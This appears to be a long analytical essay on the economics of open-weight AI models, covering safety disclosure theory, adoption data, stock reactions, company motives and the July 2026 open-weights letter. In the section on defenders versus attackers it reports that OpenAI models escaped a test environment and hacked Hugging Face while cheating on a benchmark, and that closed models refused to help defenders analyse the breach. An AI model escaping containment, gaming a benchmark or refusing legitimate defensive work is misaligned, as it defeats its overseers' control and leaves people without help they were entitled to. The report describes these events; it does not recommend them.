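Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer's reputation equals observers' estimate of its score. If every developer stayed silent, observers would give each one 50, so those above 50 would publish their test results. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

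Now suppose that testing and publishing cost 20 points. A developer with safety q gets q − 20 by publishing. If everyone below q stays silent, the silent developers average q/2, and observers give each of them that much. The developer at the threshold is indifferent between the two:

q − 20 = q/2, so q = 40.

Developers below 40 stay silent and observers rate them all at 20, which is too low for a developer at 39 and too high for one at 0. The threshold is always twice the cost, so nobody publishes if the cost reaches 50. A small company with a fairly safe model might therefore stay silent because it cannot afford thorough tests.

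### When the argument fails

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on many markets, lists the assumptions behind unravelling. For example, buyers must notice what sellers disclose and draw the right conclusion when information is missing, and quality must lie on a single scale. Several of these assumptions are doubtful for open-weight models.

Many users may ignore safety results, and somebody who uses an open-weight model inside another company's product may never see its model card. If half of all users ignore the results and give every developer 50 regardless, the benefit of publishing halves and the threshold in the example rises from 40 to 80. If more than 60% ignore them, nobody publishes. Governments and large companies are more likely to read the results, so developers that want their business have more reason to publish.

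Users may also be unable to compare the results, because developers can use different tests or test an earlier version of the model than the one they release. Official tests may not solve this. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asked American AI companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies would see the framework for the government's voluntary reviews. A company could therefore truthfully say that it took part without outsiders knowing what taking part involved.

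Developers also usually choose which tests to report. In Milgrom's example, a salesman has more results than a buyer can take in and reports the best ones. A sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This assumption protects the buyer only if he knows there are unreported results. If a developer runs 20 tests and publishes five, readers who think it ran only five will be too impressed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, therefore asks about evaluations that the developer ran but did not publish.

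A developer that expects bad results can skip the test so that it has no results to hide. Observers who cannot tell whether it ran the test will find it hard to interpret its silence. Dranove and Jin note that requiring companies to publish everything they find can make this problem worse by giving them a reason to investigate less.

Some users prefer a model that refuses less. A high refusal score may deter a novelist or security researcher whose legitimate requests keep getting refused, as it would a criminal. A developer with a safe model may therefore withhold its score to avoid putting off some of its users. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) studies markets where products differ in several ways and customers want different things. According to Dranove and Jin's summary of the result, more information can sometimes intensify price competition so much that good and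 bad companies both prefer to disclose nothing.

The company that pays for safety may also get little of the reward. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model, but the developer cannot capture the full benefit and may invest too little. A developer that gives away its weights and collects no fee doesn't get even this reward, unless it earns money from hosting or another complementary product or service.

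Even the most advanced developers can stay silent about dangerous findings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can warn the public, which helps others protect themselves. But a rival may infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Suppose that giving a warning is worth 2 to the laboratory and that the rival speeds up half the time. When it does, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. If the burden of preparing the warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, advanced laboratories will publish 10% of their dangerous findings and less advanced ones 15%. This effect matters less once the weights are released, because rivals can then measure the model's capability themselves.

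### What changes when the weights are public

Anyone with the hardware can rerun a published test on an open-weight model. This makes lying riskier and brings the market closer to Grossman's, in which buyers can check every statement. But results are harder to check if the developer withholds its test questions, perhaps because they contain dangerous information. Open weights also let a developer save money by leaving the testing to others. If people expect reliable outside results within days, the developer's own results add little, except for customers and officials who must decide before then.

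Rerunning refusal tests cannot show what a model will do once someone has removed its safeguards, so even accurate refusal rates can mislead. Inattention, poor comparability and selective testing are therefore plausible problems for open-weight models, while false scores are less likely to last. Worst-case fine-tuning measures the more relevant risk, but the result depends on the tester's skill and effort, so outsiders cannot confirm it just by rerunning a list of questions.

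### Disclosure in other markets

Companies in other industries often do not disclose the quality of their products, and customers do not always punish them for it. Dranove and Jin report that many makers of high-fat salad dressing left fat content off their labels until American law required it, and that the fattiest dressings then lost sales. Only about half of health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily published quality scores. Some took part in the scoring but asked for their results to stay private, so cost cannot have been their main reason for not publishing. The insurers that published were better on average, though the two groups overlapped. Certification could even mislead customers, as websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which did little checking, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Customers responded most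 when ratings differed from what they already believed. Nursing homes improved slightly on the measures that the government published but got worse on unpublished ones.

### What to look for in the evidence

If unravelling works for AI, developers that publish safety results should do better in later independent tests than those that stay silent, and few silent developers should have safe models. If cost is the main obstacle to publishing, some silent developers should be small ones with fairly safe models, and cheaper tests should lead more of them to publish. If developers publish selectively, their models should do worse on tests chosen by outsiders than on tests the developers chose.

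If not publishing safety results hurts a developer's reputation, the harm should show up when a model comes out without them, before outsiders have tested it. Companies might delay adopting the model, officials might warn against it, or researchers might turn down jobs with its developer. Download counts alone might not show this harm, since the people who download a model may care least about its safety.

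To test whether publishing more safety tests makes a developer more popular, researchers could compare models of similar capability, price and licence whose developers published different amounts. Comparing developers without matching their models would be less convincing, because rich and capable companies can afford both better models and more testing. Evidence from hospitals and health insurance suggests that any gain in popularity will be largest when the results surprise people, so a little-known developer with good results may benefit more than one that people already trust.

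## Evidence from adoption data and stock prices

Economic theory offers several reasons to release weights but doesn't show how much each one matters to developers. Economists have begun to estimate this from developers' choices, the number of people who built on their models, and changes in share prices, all of which are easier to measure than reputation.

### Estimating the return to openness

Jamison and Yu try to infer what developers must gain from openness from how open they choose to be. Their data cover 95 open-weight models released by Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They measure adoption by counting each model's new "children" on Hugging Face every month, which they treat as the number of developers building on it. They measure quality with Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

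Their measure of openness averages six scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for a model's weights, licence, training data and architecture, and for how easily outsiders can fine-tune it and run it. DeepSeek-R1 gets 1 for its weights, 0.5 each for its licence, architecture and ease of running, and 0 for its training data and ease of fine-tuning, so its openness is 0.42. The scoring is sometimes inconsistent. The rubric gives Meta's custom Llama licence half a point, but Llama-3.2-3B received a full point.

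Every model in Jamison and Yu's sample scores 1 for weights, so they compare more and less open releases of weights and include no closed models. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about why a developer publishes weights at all.

Their economic model has two stages. Developers first choose how open to make their models, and downstream developers then choose which one to build on. A model's attractiveness, D, depends on its quality q, its openness O and the price p of using it through an API. With Jamison and Yu's estimates filled in, the main terms are

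D = 11.1q + 6.5O − 14.9qO − 0.13p.

A small increase in openness changes D by 6.5 − 14.9q times that increase, so openness attracts more people to a weak model than to a strong one. If the developer of a model of median quality (q = 0.169) replaced a custom licence with a standard open-source one, O would rise by 0.083. The estimates imply that the number of people building on the model would then rise by about 39%, relative to the number who build on none of the models. For the best model in the sample (q = 0.575), the same change would reduce adoption by about 16% on the same measure. Jamison and Yu suggest that few people have the hardware to take advantage of a strong model's openness.

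The openness scores may exaggerate the effect of openness on adoption, because they are higher for models that are easy to fine-tune and run on ordinary hardware. People may choose such models for their small size rather than their openness.

Jamison and Yu also looked for signs that developers learn from outsiders. Across 62 pairs of successive models, models with 100 more downstream developers had successors that scored 0.05 higher on quality, on average, after adjusting for the first model's quality and the successor's size. That would be a large improvement, but the average model had only about 24 downstream developers, which corresponds to an improvement of 0.012. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak, and a quickly improving team may attract more downstream developers without learning much from them.

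Jamison and Yu argue that openness causes adoption. They point out that developers decide how open to be long before release and cannot take weights back, so a sudden burst of popularity cannot have influenced the decision. They also allow for lasting differences between developers and for market-wide changes in a given month. But a developer may know well in advance that a particular model will appeal to hobbyists, and choose an open licence for that reason.

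### What the missing benefit could be

Jamison and Yu cannot observe what openness costs a developer, so they infer it. They assume that a developer makes its model more open until the cost of going slightly further equals the benefit:

Y = φX₁ + νX₂

Y is the cost of slightly more openness, X₁ is the extra adoption it brings now, and φ is what that adoption is worth to the developer today. X₂ is the same extra adoption multiplied by how much it improves the next model and by that model's quality, discounted for the delay. ν is the value of this future improvement.

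Jamison and Yu first set φ at 2.5 and look for the costs that best explain developers' choices about how open to be. They then hold those costs fixed and estimate φ and ν from the data. The short-term benefits come to less than half of the costs. Since developers were open anyway, Jamison and Yu infer that developers expected later benefits to make up the difference, as outsiders' work improved their next models and won them more users.

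The second step puts φ at 0.03, about 80 times lower than the 2.5 Jamison and Yu used to calculate the costs in the first step. They could not resolve this inconsistency by feeding the new value back into the first step, because the calculation was unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changes the size of the estimates enormously, although they report that the long-term part stays larger than the short-term part.

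Even if short-term benefits are too small to explain openness, the rest of the benefit need not come from learning. The equation's only other term for benefits is ν, so if a company opened its models to impress recruits or officials, or because its founders believed in open research, the estimate of ν could include the value of those things too. Jamison and Yu separate present from future benefits partly by using the quality of the next model, but a company whose next model is good probably also has a better reputation. They also assume that openness doesn't directly affect current income from hosting and other complements, so ν could include some of that income.

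The short-term return was clearly positive only for Qwen. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That could mean Alibaba was better at turning new users into cloud customers, but Jamison and Yu have no revenue figures to check this.

### Developers' willingness to open their strongest models

In theory, a developer has more to lose by opening a strong model than a weak one. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tested a version of this idea on 86 language models by comparing each model's score on MMLU, a set of questions on 57 academic subjects, with the best open model's score. A 10-point lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of being open. Large technology companies were more likely than other developers to open their models, which fits the argument from complements.

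Jamison and Yu describe this as evidence that the incentive to open may weaken near the technological frontier. But Habibi measured a model's lead over open rivals, and a model can lead all of them while trailing the best closed models. Kimi K3 was in this position in July 2026, and Moonshot released its weights anyway. Jamison and Yu did find less openness closer to the frontier in their own data, but they could not separate the effect of being near the frontier from the effect of being a good model.

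A more capable model is worth more commercially, but it could also do more harm if misused and bring its developer more blame. A company that feared misuse could therefore produce the same pattern as one that wanted subscription income. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need models that are equally valuable but differ in how dangerous they are.

Habibi also finds that research-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, increased after Meta released its first LLaMA model. This supports the idea that open releases encourage outside work, though it does not show how much Meta gained from that work.

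### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Investors have money at stake, so their reaction to a release might show how valuable they expect it to be. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compared two releases. DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, but prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and prices moved at once.

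| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | No figure | −35.1% |

Taboga argues against reading either event as a sign that investors expected free Chinese models to destroy the profits of American AI companies. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1-preview, and DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. Investors took this to mean that AI would need fewer chips, so Nvidia's shares fell furthest.

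Kimi K3 was not as cheap, since running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests with it cost $2,437, only 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai and MiniMax, which sold similar models and had no large business besides AI, had the heaviest stock losses this time. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but they have other products and established customers, and their shares did not fall much. Taboga concludes that open-weight models shift profits within the industry, away from companies that have little to sell except a model.

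The fear that demand for chips would fall turned out to be wrong, at least over the following year. Cheaper AI led people to use more of it, and Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, compared with $44 billion a year earlier.

The price movements are weak evidence of how the releases affected stock prices. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not adjust for these influences and warns against treating the price changes as effects of the releases.

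The effect of openness is even harder to isolate. When prices moved, Moonshot had scheduled the release of K3's weights but not yet made them available, so investors were reacting to a strong new competitor and its promise to release the weights. They might have sold Z.ai's shares just as quickly if Moonshot had planned to keep the model closed.

A rival's share price is also weak evidence of what the developer gained. If Z.ai has to cut its prices because of K3, the savings go to Z.ai's customers, not to Moonshot. Moonshot gains if those customers switch to its own service, but they could instead run K3 themselves or rent it from another company.

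DeepSeek and Moonshot had no publicly traded shares. Shortly after K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking to list on the stock market at a value of about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual recurring revenue in June. K3 clearly attracted paying customers, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. But without a comparable valuation from just before the release, researchers cannot tell how much K3 added to Moonshot's value, let alone how much of that came from promising the weights. They could learn more by comparing how the shares of listed developers, such as Alibaba and Z.ai, move after open and closed releases.

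### Llama's decline and Qwen's rise

Meta lost most of its early lead in open models, which suggests that openness does not bring lasting attention. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models from November 2023 to March 2026. In August 2024, people built 44% of new derivatives (models made by adapting another model) on Meta's Llama. By February 2026 Llama's share was 11%, while Qwen's had risen from 1% at the start of 2024 to 69%. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, and six months later it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million.

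Greater openness does not explain the difference well. Jamison and Yu give Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B the same openness score, 0.83. Lambert and Brand see the release of the Qwen 2.5 family in September 2024 as the turning point. Alibaba kept releasing models in many sizes, including small ones that people could run cheaply, whereas Llama's use levelled off after Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025.

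However, people kept downloading the older Llama models. Llama gained about 152 million downloads in the six months after Qwen overtook it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in July 2024, was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026.

Llama lost share much faster on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies. Among the ten most-used open models there, Llama's share of tokens fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's share reached 76% in June 2025 but fell to 31% by January 2026, when a month-old Xiaomi model had 27%. Switching is easier for someone who pays per request than for someone who has fine-tuned a model and built software around it. A good open model can therefore stay in use in existing products for a long time while new customers choose other models.

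Qwen's lead continued through 2026. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models that year by mid-August. Hugging Face's figures were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face had found about half as many derivatives, 151,448, according to Constellation Research. Some of the difference could come from other download sites, such as ModelScope.

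People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face every day in the first seven months of 2026, so interest did not depend only on new launches. The total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

Comparing individual models is harder, because older and smaller ones accumulate more downloads. Lambert and Brand therefore divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. A score above 1 means the model is on track for the top ten in its size group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4 to below 1 within three months, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 to 9.6 over a similar period. DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1.

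All of these models have open weights, so openness cannot explain why only some had lasting success. OpenAI had published unusually thorough safety tests for gpt-oss, but it was also famous and used a permissive licence, and it is impossible to tell from one successful model which of these factors mattered.

Researchers' choice of models may better reflect the kind of reputation that helps a company recruit. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among scientific papers that used a single family of models, 22% used Alibaba's Qwen, 1.9% used Google's Gemma and 0.7% used gpt-oss. Gpt-oss had been available only since August 2025, which partly explains its low share. Researchers may also choose Qwen for its convenient sizes, without wanting to work for Alibaba.

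### Downloads, revenue and reputation

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so its download counts don't measure users or sales. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it may add only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

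A model's popularity on a single site can also depend on the measure used. According to baeke.info's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, 1.5% of the site's repositories received 99.2% of downloads, and no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Yet Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released that August, collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site. Likes may be a better sign of admiration than downloads, but they come only from people who use Hugging Face.

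Much of the use of open-weight models also goes through intermediaries. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) assembled the download history of 851,000 models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Citing this research, Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers compress or adapt large companies' models and publish the results under their own names, so users may give them some of the credit or blame.

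Open models also have a smaller share of spending than of usage. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) describes Nagle's research with Daniel Yue on why companies overlook open models. According to Taboga's figures, closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. At those prices, closed models would have received about 97% of the spending.

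By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's tokens, although their use had grown almost fortyfold since January 2025. At the 2025 prices, that 23% would still have accounted for about 71% of spending. OpenRouter's customers can switch between models unusually easily, and many large companies buy directly from developers, so neither figure describes the whole market.

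Attention could still bring in money indirectly. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that a single good release can win substantial use and recognition without a marketing campaign, and that many AI companies have raised large sums on less. Lambert nonetheless thinks very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, with Nvidia the clearest exception.

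To measure how an open release benefits a developer's reputation, researchers would need to know whether it brought better job applicants, cheaper investment or more favourable treatment from officials. They would also need a comparable developer that kept its model closed, since a strong model can impress people whether or not its weights are open. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

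## What developers say about open weights and how they earn money

Companies usually explain their release of model weights by pointing to benefits for other people, such as cheaper AI or more control for customers. These explanations may be sincere, but they also tend to serve the companies' own interests. According to the blog essay *Open Weight Durability*, the leaders of open developers believe in openness but would probably release less if keeping their models closed became more profitable. If so, how a company earns money should predict its position on open weights better than its stated principles do. We can check this prediction against a dispute over Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, which led most large American AI companies to take a public position.

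### Nvidia and Google

Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models and says the world needs both. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, the company argued that open models let people who defend computer networks study, adapt and run their own tools instead of depending on a few closed providers.

Nvidia has a business reason to support open-weight models, since people need chips to run them. As Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, these models could spread AI around the world and so increase Nvidia's chip sales. A market with many developers and hosts would also make Nvidia less dependent on a few very large customers.

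Nvidia recruited Mistral, Black Forest Labs and six others to develop open models on its cloud service, and the work feeds into its next Nemotron models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*. *Open Weight Durability* treats chipmakers as one of the few kinds of company that could keep paying for open models indefinitely, because the models give customers something to run and can be optimised for the maker's chips. Nvidia's stated reasons and its commercial interests both favour openness, so its behaviour cannot show which matters more to the company.

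Google has conflicting interests in open models. It sells access to Gemini, and free models limit the price it can charge. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models can hold prices down without winning much of the market, since a buyer who stays with a closed model can still use the free one to bargain. But Google also rents out computing through its cloud business, where customers can run open models.

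Google can serve both interests by releasing the less capable Gemma while keeping Gemini closed. The industry letter it signed in July 2026 recommends a similar division, with the largest models kept "for genuine frontier problems" and efficient, specialised models used for everything else. A company that sells a large model and gives away small ones can agree with that without changing what it does. Google does not appear to have explained publicly why it signed.

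### Large companies and startups

For *From OSS to Open Source AI*, Ye and Zhou (2026) interviewed ten people who work on open models and concluded that companies often release models to compete, with community values playing a smaller part. One interviewee said that startups are unlikely to release their models because they depend on income from selling access to them. Large companies have other services to sell, the interviewee said, but "for small companies, the model itself is all they have."

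Ye and Zhou's ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is. They also compared about 1.4 million software projects on GitHub with a similar number of AI models on Hugging Face. Only about 1% of the people who contributed directly to organisations' models came from outside both the organisation and Hugging Face. The cost of training helps explain this. One interviewee's company had spent more than $500 million in a year, 70% of it on computing, which is more than any volunteer could afford.

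Outsiders can still help indirectly, for instance by building software around a model. *Open Weight Durability* grants that this software once benefited developers, but most models now work with the same tools, so a programmer who improves the tools for one model also helps its rivals. This weakens one of the ways Jamison and Yu think developers recover the cost of openness, though developers can still learn from how people adapt their models.

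Moonshot is one obvious exception to the interviewee's rule about startups. It has little to sell except its models, but it publishes the weights of its best ones.

### Chinese developers

Of the Chinese developers, Alibaba has the open-weight releases that are easiest to explain, because it has a large cloud business and can earn money when people run Qwen on it. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no comparable business, so their releases need another explanation.

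One reason developers release open weights is that they cannot serve everyone who wants their models. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions three days after it announced Kimi K3. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said that publishing the weights lets a developer use computers that other companies have already paid for. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since 2022. Chan thinks the chip shortage makes open release more attractive but does not fully explain it.

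A developer that is short of computers loses less revenue by publishing its weights. Suppose 300 customers want a model, but its developer has enough computers to serve only 100. If it keeps the model closed, it turns away 200. If it publishes the weights and half of the 300 go to other hosts, 150 still want its service, so it stays full. It loses revenue only if more than 200 leave or if competition forces it to cut its price. Moonshot avoided such a price cut with K3. By the same reasoning, a developer that acquires more computers has more to lose by releasing its next model's weights.

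When other companies run Moonshot's models on their own computers, Moonshot gains users but does not necessarily earn income. Its licence partly solves this problem by requiring larger hosts to sign a separate agreement.

Open weights also help Moonshot attract customers who do not want to send their data to China. A European bank can run Kimi K3 on its own machines or rent it from an American host, so Moonshot never sees the bank's documents. But this removes only some of the distrust. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about open-weight models whose training they cannot examine, because they may not know what the models contain.

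Prestige may also encourage open releases. *Open Weight Durability* lists it among the conditions that sustain them, along with heavy investment in AI, light regulation and the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic have over everyone else. By Lerner and Tirole's reasoning, a company admired for its open models should also find it easier to recruit researchers, but this benefit is hard to separate from the appeal of working on a good model. Moonshot did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about its plans.

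The same essay predicts that a Chinese developer would stop publishing its best weights if it overtook Claude and GPT. Testing this would help distinguish between these motives, but nobody has been able to do so yet, because Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by about two months when Moonshot released it.

The Chinese government also encourages open release. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", and GZERO Media reports that he presented China's approach as a fairer alternative to closed American models. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called the spread of open weights a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. They cited the Chinese State Council's instruction to build an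 open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", as well as state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing that help developers bear heavy losses.

The committees began investigating because they feared that Chinese AI would repeat the history of Huawei's network equipment, so they were looking for a threat. Their evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants open models and helps pay for them, but it does not show that officials decide which weights a company publishes. Companies short of computers and foreign customers would have reasons to publish weights anyway.

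Government policy could also start to discourage openness. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that could cover open weights. If Beijing imposes them, how hard developers try to win exemptions would suggest how much they value foreign users.

### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 24

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights on July 27. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website). David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, responded that America could lose its lead by burdening its own developers with rules. About five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, according to Axios'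 *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were again considering restrictions on Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a blocklist of companies that American firms need a licence to deal with. The White House had considered making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

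Two days later, 179 startups published a letter against a ban. They had a commercial interest, since nearly half of the startups surveyed built their products directly on Chinese open-weight models, according to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026). The same day, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI was less hostile than the headline suggests. A spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models.

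Officials also accused Moonshot of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, in this case Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "Open source is not open season on American IP." Moonshot denied the accusation, Just Security reports. But by July 24, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was defending open models, according to Notebookcheck.

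That day 25 companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft organised it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. The other signers included Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They asked policymakers to expand access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They did not mention China or Moonshot.

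OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was glad to see support for open weights. The State of AI called this a mild thing to say about a letter he had not signed. Over the weekend, OpenAI and Google signed it.

On Monday, July 27, Moonshot published K3's weights and Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that builds and shares open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his reply to the letter the same day, and Anthropic never signed it. The letter had 133 signers by July 28 and more than 270 by August 3, according to Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft then stopped accepting new signers.

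### Does openness help people build safeguards?

In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and accepted that they expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagreed mainly about safety.

The signers compare open-weight models to open-source software, which they say becomes more secure because many people can read the code and find faults its programmers missed. People can examine open-weight models in the same way, so they should be able to find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that attackers can break into closed models too, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

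Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to make safeguards harder to build as easier, because a developer cannot easily guard, monitor or withdraw released weights.

Both sides have a point. Researchers who have a model's weights can learn more about it and check whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning, which can help them find better ones. But they cannot install a better safeguard on copies that other people have downloaded. Most users of open-source software want security patches because unpatched faults expose them to attack, but someone who wants a model to write malware has no reason to install a patch that makes it refuse.

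Ye and Zhou's study gives another reason to doubt the comparison with software. In discussions of open-source software, 42.7% of messages were bug reports and 28.2% were suggestions for improvement. In discussions of open models, the largest group, 40.0%, were requests for help using the model, and 22.3% were about its performance. Researchers often publish safety problems elsewhere, so these figures don't show that outsiders find few of them. But they suggest that the collective repair the signers admire in software is much rarer for AI models.

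The signers wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, while Amodei objected to the claim that it "necessarily" makes safeguards easier to develop. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company, that might make open-weight models safer. The signers and Amodei disagree about what is likely, and either side could change its mind if safeguards that survive fine-tuning became available.

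### Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

The signers also argue that criminals already use advanced AI to attack computer systems, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. Open models give that ability to defenders who could not train a model themselves. This argument favours open release only if open weights help defenders more than they help attackers, who can download them too.

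Nvidia's best example is an attack on Hugging Face that July. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the company's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Its staff instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own computers to examine more than 17,000 actions.

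The episode shows that an open model can be valuable when closed services refuse legitimate work, and that keeping weights closed does not prevent every attack. It is weaker evidence for releasing ever more capable weights, because a closed developer could solve the same problem by giving approved defenders a version that refuses less. Attackers also use open models. The House committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

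Neither incident shows how often open models help attackers or defenders. To find out, researchers would need to estimate what each group could have done without the release. The Hugging Face staff had few alternatives that day, while the bank attacker might have been able to use another model.

Amodei's main counterexample comes from biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon. Defenders would then have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, which he expects to take years even if everything goes well. Attackers would still be faster if both sides had the same model. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a defender can sometimes fix a flaw soon after finding it.

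The signers discuss cybersecurity but not biology, and their argument could hold for only one of them. A model that cannot help with biological weapons might still be a good hacking tool, so its developer would have to weigh the two risks separately.

### Should testing decide?

Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks people should use the tests to find out whether open models are riskier, rather than assume the answer.

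The signers also support rigorous evaluation, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That could mean waiting until someone has been harmed. Waiting is more dangerous with an open model, because its developer cannot recall it. If "demonstrated" includes harm shown in a laboratory, the two positions are closer.

A closed model can pass a safety test with the help of filters and account checks, but an open-weight model would have to be safe without them. A rule that applies the same test to both could therefore block the most capable open models while allowing closed ones of equal ability. Amodei could reply that the open models really are riskier, and the signers could object that the test doesn't measure benefits, such as the help that Hugging Face got from GLM-5.2.

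A purely American rule would also not cover the model that started the argument, because Moonshot can publish weights from Beijing without American approval. The rule would mainly restrain Moonshot's American competitors, as Sacks warned. Amodei acknowledges that testing has to be global to work and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

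### Was Anthropic protecting its business?

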